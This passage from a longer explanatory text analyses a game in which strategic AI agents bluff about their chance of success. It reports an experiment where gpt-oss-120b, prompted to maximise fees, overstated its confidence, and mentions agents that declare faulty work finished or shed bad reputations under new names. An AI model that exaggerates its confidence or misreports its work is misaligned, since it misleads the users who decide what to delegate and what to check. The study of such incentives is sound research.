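Suppose a finished task is worth 10 to the user, her own effort costs 4, and the agent charges 1. By the formula given earlier, she should delegate when the agent's chance of success is above 1 − (4 − 1)/10, or 0.7. Suppose also that the agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. Delegating earns her an average of 8 on an easy task and 2 on a hard one, while doing any task herself earns 6. She expects 60% of tasks to be easy for the agent. If the agent always told the truth, she would delegate exactly the easy ones and average 7.2 per task, 1.2 more than with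 no agent.

Suppose strategic agents report high confidence on every task. If half of agents are honest, high reports come from the 60% of tasks that are easy and the 20% that are hard and go to a strategic agent. Three quarters of high reports are then for easy tasks, and a high report means a 0.75 chance of success. That is above 0.7, so she still delegates, but her average falls to 6.4 and she loses two thirds of her gain.

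If only a fifth of agents are honest, a task with a high report has about a 0.69 chance of success, so she stops delegating altogether. Even an honest agent with an easy task loses the work, because she cannot tell its report from a bluff. At this level of ability, she delegates only if she believes that at least a quarter of agents are honest. If she expected more than two thirds of tasks to be easy for the agent, she would delegate even if she knew it was strategic.

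### Why honest reporting breaks down

In the last round, a strategic agent has no reputation left to protect, so if the user delegates after a high report but not after a low one, the agent always reports high.

Honesty cannot be an equilibrium in the first round, even though the agent still has a second fee to earn. Suppose the user expects every agent to be honest in that round. She then takes any high report to mean that the task was easy, and any agent fails an easy task one time in ten. A strategic agent with a hard task can therefore report high, collect the fee and fail, and she will blame bad luck rather than doubt the agent's honesty or ability. The bluff doesn't reduce the agent's chance of earning the second fee, so the agent gains by bluffing. Arghal and colleagues prove that honesty is not an equilibrium in either round, setting aside cases in which both sides could do better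 in the last round.

The argument depends on the user being certain that the agent's reports are accurate. The programmer in the previous section thought "90%" might mean 70%, and so would have counted the same failure as evidence against the agent. In the game, too, a failure can harm the agent's reputation only if the user already suspects that the agent might be bluffing.

### What one failure does to a reputation

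How far a strategic agent bluffs depends on how a failure would affect its reputation. Arghal and colleagues distinguish three regions of belief in which the user would initially act on a high report. The agent's reputation is robust if she would still trust it after a failure, fragile if she would trust it after a success but not after a failure, and exposed if she would stop trusting it after acting on a high report, whatever the outcome. They define the regions by assuming that strategic agents always report high.

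In the example, suppose that 80% of tasks are easy for a high-ability agent and 40% for a low-ability one. The table shows the chance of success that a high report implies, before the first task and after its outcome.

| Belief that the agent is honest | Belief that its ability is high | Before the first task | After a success | After a failure | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 69% | not delegated | not delegated | No trust |
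| 50% | 50% | 75% | 76% | 65% | Fragile |
| 80% | 50% | 83% | 83% | 71% | Robust |
| 68% | 5% | 72% | 69% | 57% | Exposed |

After a success in the fragile case, the user's belief that the agent's ability is high rises from 50% to 62.5%, but her belief that it is honest falls from 50% to 45%, because strategic agents make high reports more often. In the exposed case, the fall in her belief that the agent is honest is larger, and she trusts the agent less after a success than she did before.

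A strategic agent with a robust reputation always bluffs, however much it values the future, because the user would delegate the next task to it anyway. Very high trust therefore removes the incentive for honesty that was supposed to justify that trust. In the example, this happens once the user is about 78% sure that the agent is honest.

When its reputation is fragile, the agent risks future fees by bluffing. If it admits that a task is hard, it loses the current fee but is sure to get the next one. Bluffing earns it the current fee, with a 70% chance that it fails and loses the next. Bluffing on every hard task pays only when the current fee is worth more to the agent than 70% of the next, which means a δ above about 0.41.

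A more patient agent bluffs some of the time. It cannot stop altogether, because the user would then excuse every failure and bluffing would again have no penalty. In the example where half of agents are honest, it bluffs on two sevenths (about 29%) of hard tasks. At that rate, one failure leaves her indifferent between trusting it again and not, and she sometimes does. If the agent is still more patient, it bluffs at the same rate, and only how often she forgives a failure changes.

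An exposed agent loses the user's trust just by taking the work. It always bluffs if it values the current fee more than the next one, and sometimes bluffs even if it doesn't.

### When sounding unsure pays

A strategic agent with a hard task may admit that the task is hard, because if the user then rejects the agent, the user won't see the failure that would probably have followed. An agent with an easy task can gain from under-reporting, or saying that the task is hard, only if the user treats a low report at least as favourably as a high one.

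Honest agents make strategic under-reporting difficult, because they always report easy tasks as easy. If 60% of agents were honest and every strategic agent reported the opposite of the truth, users would still hear "high" on 60% of easy tasks and only 40% of hard ones, so a high report would still make an easy task more likely. Arghal and colleagues prove that strategic under-reporting requires the user to believe that fewer than half of agents are honest. Even then, the strategic agent also over-reports, calling every easy task hard and some hard tasks easy. Changing the fee, the reward or the user's effort cannot remove the one-half limit. An agent that seems too modest is therefore more likely to be poorly calibrated than strategic, unless the user has reason to think most agents are dishonest.

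### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model from 2025, play the agent. The prompt stated the model's true chance of success, either 85% or 15%, so a false report could not result from the model misjudging its own ability. It also told the model that it was a strategic agent of high ability, that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth, and that it should maximise its weighted fees. The user would be a perfect Bayesian who looked only one round ahead. The researchers created 100 situations by varying the weight on the current fee and the user's beliefs about honesty and ability. They presented each kind of task 20 times in each situation.

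The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98% of those it would probably complete. The next table compares its rate of bluffing on hard tasks with the equilibrium rate.

| Reputation | Source of the rate | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.45 | δ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| Robust | Equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
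| Fragile | Model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
| Fragile | Equilibrium | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |

The model bluffed more when the current fee mattered most, as an agent with a fragile reputation should, but it did the same when its reputation was robust. In the robust cases, it predicted it would receive only 44% of the next fee, although it would certainly have received all of it. For fragile reputations at low δ, the model's average rate is close to the equilibrium average of 57%, but this is partly a coincidence. The equilibrium rates range from 14% to 93% depending on the user's beliefs, whereas the model's rates stayed between 52% and 62%.

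The 56% figure also depends on the wording of the prompt. The main experiment asked the model to write down the payoff it expected from each report before choosing one. Four other versions produced rates between 62% and 86%. All the versions gave the model a fee to maximise and said that it need not be truthful, so the experiment does not show that the model would exaggerate for gain in ordinary use. Arghal and colleagues argue that a model can acquire such a goal without anyone designing it, since earlier research found that training on human feedback can produce manipulative and flattering behaviour.

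In a second test, the model had to estimate its own chances of correctly answering real multiple-choice mathematics questions. It answered each question twice, once when simply asked for its confidence and once as a move in the game.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Overconfidence gap | 0.096 | 0.192 |
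| Average confidence when right minus average when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy of answers given at least 90% confidence | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The overconfidence gap doubled, mostly because the answers got worse. Stated confidence rose by 3.5 points while accuracy fell by 6.1, and the researchers could not identify why accuracy fell. Whatever the reason, stated confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, which matters more to a user. More than half of the reports in the game were exactly 100%, so the user had little basis for choosing which answers to check.

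A user who saw the outcomes could discover the exaggeration quickly. In the game, reports of at least 90% averaged about 98% but were right 74% of the time. By the method in the previous section, it takes about seven outcomes to tell those two success rates apart at odds of 20 to 1. However, discounting the reports would not restore the lost discrimination.

### How much the user loses

Arghal and colleagues used the model's reporting in the first experiment to estimate what a user would lose over two rounds. A naive user, who takes every report at face value, would lose 68% of the gain from delegating to an agent that always reports honestly. A sophisticated user, who knows how strategic agents report and responds as well as she can, would still suffer 71% of the naive user's loss, because the reports lack information that honest reports would contain. The other 29% comes from trusting the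 reports too much.

The user's loss in the earlier example has the same two parts. When half of agents are honest, strategic agents that always report high reduce her gain from 1.2 to 0.4 per task. Knowing their strategy doesn't help, because delegating after a high report is still her best choice. When only a fifth are honest, a naive user keeps delegating and averages 5.92, slightly less than the 6 she would get with no agent. A sophisticated user stops delegating and gets 6, which is 0.08 more than the naive user but 1.2 less than she would get if every agent reported honestly.

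If every agent is strategic, the naive user's loss falls from 562% of the possible gain when all agents have low ability to 36% when all have high ability. She does better without an agent unless at least 64% of agents have high ability. When more than 73% do, she also does better than a user who knows the reporting strategy but misjudges the population, because that user rejects too many able agents.

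These estimates assume that every strategic agent reports high in the second round, where about two thirds of the naive user's loss occurs. The researchers measured only the first round. They also assumed that low-ability agents report the way a model did in the role of a high-ability agent. When they tested the low-ability role in 20 situations, with a different prompt, bluffing was 11 points less common. In the other direction, the prompt version that produced the least informative reports raised the naive user's loss from 68% to 85%.

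### What two rounds and an ideal user leave out

The game's second round can represent all later interactions, but it reduces them to one fee that the agent either keeps or loses. The user sees at most one outcome before the final decision, so the game cannot show how quickly a user who saw thirty outcomes would detect an agent's exaggeration, or whether a user who had given up on the agent would ever return.

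Unlike real users, the ideal user also starts out knowing how often agents succeed on easy and hard tasks, how many agents are probably honest, and what strategy the dishonest ones follow. The programmer had to estimate the success rates from her own record. A user who does not know how often a capable, honest agent fails cannot tell how suspicious a failure should make her. She might punish honest mistakes too heavily or excuse bluffs for too long, and either would change what the agent gains from bluffing. None of these experiments had human participants, so they do not show which error is more common.

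Doula, Herzog and colleagues (2026) study the user's side in their position paper *Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making*. They argue that designers should treat decision support as a repeated game in which the uncertainty an AI displays affects how people come to rely on it. The AI makes a recommendation and states its uncertainty, and the user either accepts the recommendation or makes the effort to verify it. Whether she considers the stated uncertainty depends on the feedback and rewards the interface gives for her choice.

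Arghal and colleagues describe a pilot study with 180 participants that tested this by adding feedback after every item and a rule that scored users' decisions. Participants then verified more often and accepted about half as many wrong recommendations without checking. This is evidence that an interface can make people more careful. It is weaker evidence that they learned how far to trust the AI, because people who are scored on their decisions may check more even if they have learned nothing about its accuracy. The AI also followed a fixed rule for stating its uncertainty, so it could not adapt to more careful users. Participants saw the outcome of every item, so the study did not include the selective feedback that protects an agent in the Confidence Game.

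### When users can stop checking

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, let both sides adapt over many interactions. They define trust as checking less often, which makes it observable in people and machines alike. The model has a population of users and a population of AI developers. Developers choose between safe systems, which cost more to make, and unsafe ones, which risk a penalty. Users choose among five strategies:

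- always adopt the system and never check it;
- never adopt it;
- adopt it at first, check every round and stop using it if it proves unsafe;
- check every round until it has been safe several times in a row, then only occasionally;
- check every round until it has been unsafe several times in a row, then stop using it and check only occasionally.

In both populations, strategies that earn more spread through imitation. The outcome depends on the extra cost of safety, the penalty for unsafe systems and the cost to users of checking. Three simple outcomes can be stable. If unsafe systems harm users, developers can settle on making unsafe systems that nobody adopts. If unsafe systems still benefit users somewhat and the penalty is below the cost of safety, everyone adopts unsafe systems. If the penalty is above the cost of safety, everyone can adopt safe ones. More than one of these outcomes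 can be stable at once, in which case the starting point affects which one is reached.

User checks can make up for a weak penalty, at least for a while. In one set of simulations, a developer gained 4 per round from adoption, safety cost 0.5 and the penalty for being unsafe was only 0.1. If users never check, a developer earns 3.9 per round by being unsafe and 3.5 by being safe. If users check every round and leave after the first bad one, an unsafe developer averages 0.39 per round over ten rounds. With these payoffs, a developer does better by being safe as long as at least roughly 11% of users keep checking and the rest always adopt.

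Each user would prefer someone else to do the checking. Once most developers are safe, users who never check save money and their strategy spreads, until developers can profit from unsafe systems again. When checking had a low cost, the simulated developers became safe and stayed that way. At a cost of 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, it collapsed and users stopped adopting the systems. When Bashir and colleagues replaced imitation with learning by trial and error for both users and developers, safety persisted at higher checking costs because some users kept trying strategies that included checking.

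The model does not include stated confidence, and a check always reveals whether a system is safe. Users are all alike, and regulators appear only through the penalty. But as with a robust reputation in the Confidence Game, a source loses its reason to be trustworthy once users trust it completely.

### When reputation restrains an agent

Reputation can greatly reduce bluffing without eliminating it. In the earlier example, where half of agents are honest, a patient agent bluffs on 29% of hard tasks in the first round instead of all of them. The user averages about 6.97 on the first-round task and gets 81% of the gain she would get from an honest agent, compared with 33% from a short-sighted agent.

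That improvement happens only if she is ready to leave after a failure and the agent cares enough about keeping her. In the example, the agent must value the next fee at least 1.43 times as much as the current one. The same calculation applies when the fees differ, so an agent that behaves well on equal tasks may bluff on one that pays twice as much, as Sobel's dishonest source might. An agent that can return under a new name, or whose developer will soon replace it, has less to lose from a failure.

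The user also has to notice the failure, which is hard when agents declare faulty work finished, as Cuadron and Gupta's did. If the user in the example discovered only half of failures and counted the rest as successes, a bluff on a hard task would have a 35% chance of losing her trust, instead of 70%. The next fee would then have to be worth almost three times the current one to deter the agent from bluffing. This estimate ignores any change in how she interprets apparent successes.

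Only reputation deters bluffing in the Confidence Game, because the agent's pay does not depend on success. Paying the fee only for working results would not stop the bluffing, since a hard task still succeeds 30% of the time and its expected fee is therefore positive. Adding a penalty for each failure could stop it. In the example, a hard task becomes unprofitable for the agent once the penalty exceeds three sevenths of the fee, while an easy task stays profitable until the penalty reaches nine times the fee. Between those limits, even an agent that expects no future dealings does best to report honestly, as long as the user can tell when it has failed.

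## Theory of shared reputation: using other people's experience

A user who works alone may never gather enough outcomes to judge an agent. By the earlier calculations, the programmer needs about 20 tasks to detect that the agent is right only 70% of the time when it says "90%", but about 245 to detect that it is right 85% of the time. She also has to start again for each new kind of work and each new version of the agent. If ten people use the same agent on similar tasks and share their results, 25 tasks each would be enough to detect the smaller gap.

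Shared results also reduce the damage from selective feedback, because a programmer who has given up on a good agent may reconsider after seeing colleagues succeed with it. This stops working if everyone follows the same shared record and has the same threshold, because one early run of failures can then make them all quit at once.

### Adding up reports

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple way to pool reports, which they designed for online commerce. After each transaction, a user reports an amount of satisfaction *r* and an amount of dissatisfaction *s*. The system adds up everyone's reports and computes the expected chance of a good outcome as

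(*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2).

This is the Beta-Bernoulli estimate with a Beta(1, 1) prior, applied to everyone's outcomes combined. The programmer's own seven successes and three failures give 67%. If one colleague reports 28 successes and 12 failures and another reports 35 and 15, the totals are 70 and 30, and the estimate is 71/102, or about 70%. As before, an outcome that two people report should count only once.

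Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to reports on valuable transactions, so that an agent cannot build a reputation on trivial ones. They describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings from honest sales and from rating each other favourably. The buyer became suspicious and withdrew just before the purchase.

The system multiplies its totals by a forgetting factor before adding each new report, so that old reports count for less, just as a single user can discount her own old counts. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) adapted the system to negotiations between language models and used a factor of 0.9. If each negotiation adds one unit of evidence, the total stays below 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, and the estimate stays between 1/12 and 11/12.

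The same limit can cancel the benefit of pooling. If 100 users each report one outcome a day and the system multiplies its existing evidence by 0.95 each time a report arrives, its total evidence never exceeds 20 outcomes, or a few hours' worth. Applying the factor once a day instead would keep the equivalent of about 2,000 outcomes.

### Deciding whose reports to believe

Reporters may lie, or they may honestly describe work unlike the programmer's. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) gives less weight to reporters whose past reports poorly predicted the user's own results.

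The user first computes the probability that an agent's true success rate lies within a chosen margin of her estimate, and asks others only if that probability is too low. With a margin of 10 percentage points, the programmer's first ten outcomes give a probability of about 53%. Thirty outcomes at the same success rate give nearly 80%, and a hundred give about 97%.

Suppose she asks a colleague, who reports nine successes and one failure. That report implies a success rate of 83% by the formula above. Teacy and colleagues divide the range of success rates into five equal bands, so the report falls in the band from 80% to 100%. The programmer looks up the colleague's earlier reports in that band and counts the successes and failures she then had with those agents. From those counts she estimates the probability that the true success rate after such reports lies in the band. The lower this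 probability, the more she shrinks the report towards a state of no information.

If 18 of the 20 tasks that followed such reports succeeded, the probability is 82%, and the colleague's new report counts as about 5.5 successes and 0.9 failures. If only six of ten succeeded, the probability is 5%, and the ten reported outcomes together count as about a fifth of one outcome.

In simulations with 20 reporters, Teacy and colleagues compared TRAVOS with a version of the beta system that discards reports far from the average. When half or all of the reporters lied, TRAVOS was at least as accurate as the beta system, and it improved as the user gained experience with the reporters. When every reporter lied, both methods did worse than assuming a 50% success rate for every agent. The beta system did slightly better than TRAVOS when all the reporters were merely imprecise and the user had fewer than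 ten past interactions with each.

TRAVOS wastes information when a reporter is consistently wrong. If a colleague's "90%" regularly turns out to mean 60% for the programmer, she could correct for it, just as she corrects an agent's stated confidence, but TRAVOS would ignore the colleague. TRAVOS also assumes that agents do not change, so an honest colleague can look unreliable because a developer updated the agent after the colleague's report.

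### Why counting successes hides overconfidence

Even if every reporter is honest, the beta system cannot distinguish agent A from agent B in the earlier example. Both succeeded at 70 of 100 tasks, so both have a rating of about 0.70, although A always stated 90% confidence and B always stated 70%. Their Brier scores differ, at 0.25 for A and 0.21 for B.

Real models can differ in the same way. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models to estimate their chance of completing each of 93 software tasks before trying it. Three of the models each passed 80.6% of the tasks. The table's Brier scores are calculated from the paper's reported skill scores. For these three models, a forecast of 80.6% on every task would have had a Brier score of 0.156.

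| Model | Average stated chance | Tasks passed | Brier score | Simulated auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 0.147 | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 0.174 | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 0.187 | 5.4% |

The last column comes from simulated auctions in which each model competed against a random maximum price. Each bid was calculated from the model's stated chance of success and expected cost, so a more confident model generally bid lower. Gemini won about 16 times as often as GPT-5.2, although both had the same pass rate. A reputation based on successes would not correct this, because it would rate the two models equally.

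The Brier score does not show whether an agent is overconfident or underconfident. GPT-5.2 scored worst of the three because it was underconfident. To correct for an agent's error, a user therefore also needs the signed calibration gap or, better, the success rate at each level of stated confidence. A few thousand shared outcomes may be enough to estimate those success rates.

### Reputation from a proper scoring rule

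A scoring rule is proper if an agent gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes, and strictly proper if any other report gives it a worse one. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, give a short proof for the Brier score. If the true chance of success is *q* and the agent reports *p*, its expected score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when *p* = *q*. If an agent has a 70% chance of success, reporting 90% instead of 70% worsens its expected score by 0.04.

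In the Confidence Game, a bluff that happened to succeed brought the agent little or no penalty. With a Brier-based reputation, exaggeration worsens the agent's expected score whether or not anyone suspects it. But the proof covers only an agent that cares only about its score. If the agent also earns a fee for each delegated task, it may exaggerate to get past the programmer's 80% threshold and accept an expected penalty of 0.04.

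The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the average Brier score equals uncertainty plus calibration error minus resolution. Uncertainty is *o*(1 − *o*), where *o* is the overall success rate. Calibration error is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the success rate at that confidence. Resolution is the average squared gap between the success rate at each confidence level and the overall rate, so it measures how well the reports separate easier tasks from harder ones.

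| Agent | Uncertainty | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.21 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

A reputation built on the Brier score therefore rewards calibration, but it rewards C even more for showing which fixes need checking.

Uncertainty depends on the tasks, so an agent can improve its score by choosing easy ones. An agent that says 100% on tasks it gets right 95% of the time scores 0.05. It is overconfident, yet it appears far better than the perfectly calibrated B, which scores 0.21 on harder tasks.

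Comparing agents with a baseline on the same tasks removes most of this advantage. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov have agents forecast events that people also bet on in prediction markets, then subtract each agent's Brier score from the market price's. If the market puts an event at 60%, the agent says 80% and the event happens, the agent gains 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. An agent that copies the market price gets zero, however easy the questions are.

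Coding tasks rarely have a market price, but the success rate of other agents on similar tasks could serve as a baseline. An agent could still seek out tasks where that baseline is inaccurate. The comparison also needs a lot of data. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an 80% chance of detecting an average advantage of 0.02 over the market requires about 350 forecasts.

A single score can also mislead when an agent does different types of task. *AgentReputation* (2026) gives the example of an agent with a 92% success rate on 500 debugging tasks, which is little evidence of whether it can audit software for security flaws. The paper proposes keeping a separate record for each type of task and noting how strictly the work was checked. The simulated job market in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) likewise keeps a separate discounted beta rating for each agent on each type of task.

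### When the record describes a different agent

A shared record is useful only if the past outcomes came from the agent that will do the next task. After an update, a long record can be worse than a short one. Suppose an agent has 700 successes and 300 failures, and its developer replaces the model with one that is right 90% of the time. Without forgetting, the beta rating would reach 80% only after about 1,000 more outcomes. A rating based on the programmer's own record of 21 successes and nine failures would get there after about 36.

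Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that updating an AI to a more accurate model can make a person and the AI perform worse together. This can happen if the new model fails on cases that the old one got right, because the person has learned to trust the AI on those cases. They measured an update's compatibility by the share of the old model's correct answers that the new one also gets right, and they proposed training methods that penalise new errors.

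Ofengenden and Andriushchenko later compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 and found that the error in stated confidence can also switch between overconfidence and underconfidence. An update could therefore preserve every correct answer and still make users' adjustments for that error wrong.

Even when the model stays the same, a different prompt or set of tools can produce a different agent. Fradkin and Krishnan describe an agent as a bundle of a model, the software that runs it and the information its operator supplies. When they added to each model's prompt a summary of its past results on other tasks, the average gap between stated confidence and success rate fell from about 11 points to 6. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same general approach, basing confidence statements on demonstrated performance. A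 calibration record from before a change in prompt or tools would misdescribe the agent afterwards.

Shared ratings are also harder to interpret when many copies of an agent run in parallel. If copies with different prompts work under one name, their rating is an average that may fit none of them. Users cannot tell when records under different names describe identical copies. Identical copies can also make the same mistake at the same time, so a hundred outcomes from them may provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones.

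An agent can also escape a bad record by taking a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models players who meet at random and either cooperate or cheat. Everyone can cooperate if names are permanent, because others punish a cheater in the next round, but if new names are free, a cheater can return as a newcomer. Established players can prevent this by treating all newcomers badly for a while, which puts anyone who starts again at a disadvantage. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium achieves significantly more cooperation than this strategy does.

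The beta system makes it easy for an agent to start again under a new name. A newcomer has a rating of 50%, and three successes raise it to 80%, the programmer's threshold. An agent that is right 70% of the time has a 34% chance of succeeding on its first three tasks. If it drops each name at the first failure, it needs about three names on average to reach the threshold. A lower starting rating, or one that takes more outcomes to change, would make this harder, but honest newcomers would also have to work longer for little reward.

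Friedman and Resnick consider two alternatives. An entry fee makes new names costly but also keeps out participants who have little to gain. An anonymous certificate that each person can obtain only once per community stops people from starting over under a new name, without revealing who they are. With AI agents, the certificate would probably have to belong to the operator, because one operator can run any number of copies.

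### Registries for AI agents

The largest public attempt to share reputations between AI agents is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. It is meant to let agents from different organisations find and assess each other without a prior relationship. The first draft (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025, *ERC-8004*) proposed that clients publish feedback files with an optional rating, task identifier and proof of payment. A later version (Ethereum, *ERC-8004*) requires a score from 0 to 100 and allows two descriptive tags and a link to a file with more detail.

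Neither version has a field for the confidence an agent stated before the task. A client could add it to the feedback file, but the standard's summary function averages only the scores. An agent's registration file has no set field for its underlying model, and the agent's owner can change the file or transfer the identity. The feedback stays attached to the identity, so someone could buy an identity with a good reputation and use it for a different agent.

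The contracts went live in January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined their use on three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, until mid-May. It found about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 feedback records. Many of the registered identities may represent copies of the same few designs, since 50 texts accounted for 77% of the roughly 99,000 usable descriptions.

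The live contracts accept almost any number as a score. Some clients rated agents from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100 under the same tag, and still others entered revenue in dollars. Because the summary is a simple average, one extreme value can change it completely. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and one more record of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

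Fake feedback is cheap as well. The contracts stop an agent's registered owner from rating it, but the owner can open other accounts. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of manipulating a reputation between $0.0027 and $0.055, depending on the blockchain. On Ethereum, they flagged 73.5% of reviewers as probable members of coordinated groups, and removing those reviewers would leave 15.8% of rated agents with no feedback. The corresponding figures were 59.2% and 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain, and 90.6% and 86.8% on Base. More than 98% of feedback records had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, according to *AgentValve* (2026), so a user usually cannot tell whether the rated work took place.

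A method like TRAVOS could discount some of these reviewers, but only after a user had compared their past claims with her own experience. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed extension, ties penalties to one identity across several blockchains, so that an agent cannot escape a penalty by registering under a new name on one of those blockchains.

Foresight Arena does record stated confidence. Before each deadline, an agent publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its probabilities, which fixes them without revealing them. The agent then reveals the probabilities, and a contract checks that they match the fingerprint. Once the events are settled, the contract computes the agent's Brier score and its advantage over the market, and both accumulate in the agent's ERC-8004 record. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov have published only simulated comparisons between agents so far.

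This arrangement prevents an agent from changing a forecast after the fact. But anyone with a blockchain address can enter, so an operator could run many slightly different agents and advertise whichever was luckiest. The scores measure confidence about outside events, such as election results. An agent that forecasts those well may still misjudge whether its own code works, and no market or independent oracle settles that question for the programmer.

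## Experiments with human advisers

Pooling reports gives a user more outcomes to learn from, but she still has to judge from them how far to trust the agent. Psychologists have studied how people make this judgment about human advisers, largely by testing two rival hypotheses. The first, the confidence heuristic, is that people take confidence as a sign of accuracy and so believe the more confident adviser. The second, the calibration hypothesis, is that people also notice whether an adviser's confidence matches her accuracy, and trust her less once they find out she was overconfident.

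The hypotheses make the same prediction about an adviser with no record. Tenney's 2011 dissertation, *The Social Consequences of Self Knowledge*, calls their common starting point the presumption of calibration. People assume that an adviser judges her own knowledge well until they get evidence about it. A listener who relies only on the confidence heuristic is using a single-turn model, and one who revises that presumption is using a reputation model. Psychologists often call an adviser calibrated if she is confident when right and unconfident when wrong, which is closer to what earlier sections called discrimination.

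### When a confident witness makes a mistake

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues tested the calibration hypothesis with invented court testimony in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). Jarrett describes both of their experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007). In one, 48 students each read one of four versions of a transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted being uncertain. In half the versions, the witness also wrongly said that the thief left the victim's room an hour and a half before the time the victim gave. Readers found the confident witness more credible when the testimony had no mistake, but the uncertain witness more credible when it had one.

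In the other experiment, 103 participants read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an unconfident one. They found the confident witness more credible at first, but this reversed when they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. That mistake had nothing to do with the accident, so it affected the confident witness's account of the crash only by changing how much participants trusted his confidence. A reputation model describes this kind of inference, although participants made it from a single outcome.

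Judging people by their calibration seems to take effort. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* (Tenney and colleagues, 2011) reports four experiments comparing adults with children aged five and six. Both groups used confidence and accuracy to judge whom to believe, but only the adults put less trust in people whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Adults did this less well when they had to do a second task at the same time. A programmer who glances at an agent's reports while doing other work may therefore notice that it sounds sure and that it sometimes fails, without connecting the two.

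### Mistakes with a good excuse

A confident adviser can be wrong through bad luck. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don’t)*, reported two further experiments with opposing witnesses. They concluded that a source's credibility depends on whether it was justified in believing what it said. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, repeated one of these experiments online with 108 people. Two witnesses to a car accident identified the same man as a passenger, one confidently and the other with doubts. Participants then learned that the identification was wrong, and later that the real passenger had an identical twin who was also friends with the driver.

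In a second experiment, with 109 people, Pozzi and Mazzarella reversed the situation. Both witnesses were right about the passenger, but camera footage then showed that neither could have seen his face. Participants rated credibility from 1 to 6 at each stage and chose which witness to believe.

| What participants knew | Confident witness | Unconfident witness | Share believing the confident witness |
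|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: testimony only | 4.38 | 3.79 | 63% |
| Both were wrong | 2.67 | 4.10 | 22% |
| Both had a good excuse | 4.07 | 3.94 | 63% |
| Experiment 2: testimony only | 4.42 | 4.03 | 65% |
| Both were right | 4.79 | 4.10 | 74% |
| Both had been guessing | 3.43 | 3.94 | 49% |

The excuse restored most of the confident witness's credibility, though his rating stayed slightly below its starting point. In the 2008 experiment, which had 105 participants, his credibility recovered fully. The lucky guess lowered his credibility, and people rated him below the unconfident witness even though he had been right.

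Judging the evidence as well as the outcome makes sense for predicting the next answer, because a witness misled by an identical twin is unlikely to be misled that way again. But excuses become less convincing as they accumulate. An agent that says "90%" has already allowed for failing one task in ten, bad luck included. If the programmer's agent fails nine tasks in thirty rather than three, its confidence is too high, even if it has a plausible excuse each time. Experiments with one-off testimony can't show whether people would notice this. The programmer may also be unable to see what evidence the agent had, and then she can't excuse a reasonable mistake or spot a lucky guess.

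### When checking is free, costly or impossible

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, showed participants several outcomes instead of one and gave them a chance to win money for accurate answers. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated strangers' weights from photographs of their head and shoulders. An adviser who had supposedly seen a full-body picture then named a ten-pound range and said how confident they were in it. Participants could revise their estimates before learning the true weight.

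Each participant had one of four invented advisers. The adviser's confidence averaged either 95% or 30%, and the adviser was right about either all or none of the first five photographs. Participants later rated qualities such as competence and reliability. High confidence raised the average rating of accurate advisers from 3.67 to 4.00 and lowered that of inaccurate advisers from 2.84 to 2.23.

The researchers also measured influence, defined as how far participants moved from their original estimate towards the advice, as a percentage of the gap between the two. Over the first five photographs, participants moved about 85% of the way towards the advice of accurate advisers and 50% of the way towards that of inaccurate ones. The advisers' confidence made no reliable difference. Participants rated advisers lower for overconfidence, but there was no reliable sign that they followed their advice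 less because of it.

These advisers were far easier to judge than most AI agents. A calibrated adviser who was 95% sure each time would be wrong five times in a row about once in three million runs. One who was 30% sure would be right five times in a row only about once in 400, so the modest but accurate adviser was badly calibrated too. Participants rated that adviser only slightly lower for it, and in the second study they did not reliably do even that. Pozzi and Mazzarella's unconfident witness was likewise judged no worse for turning out to be right. Advisers in these experiments lost reputation for overconfidence rather than for poor calibration in general.

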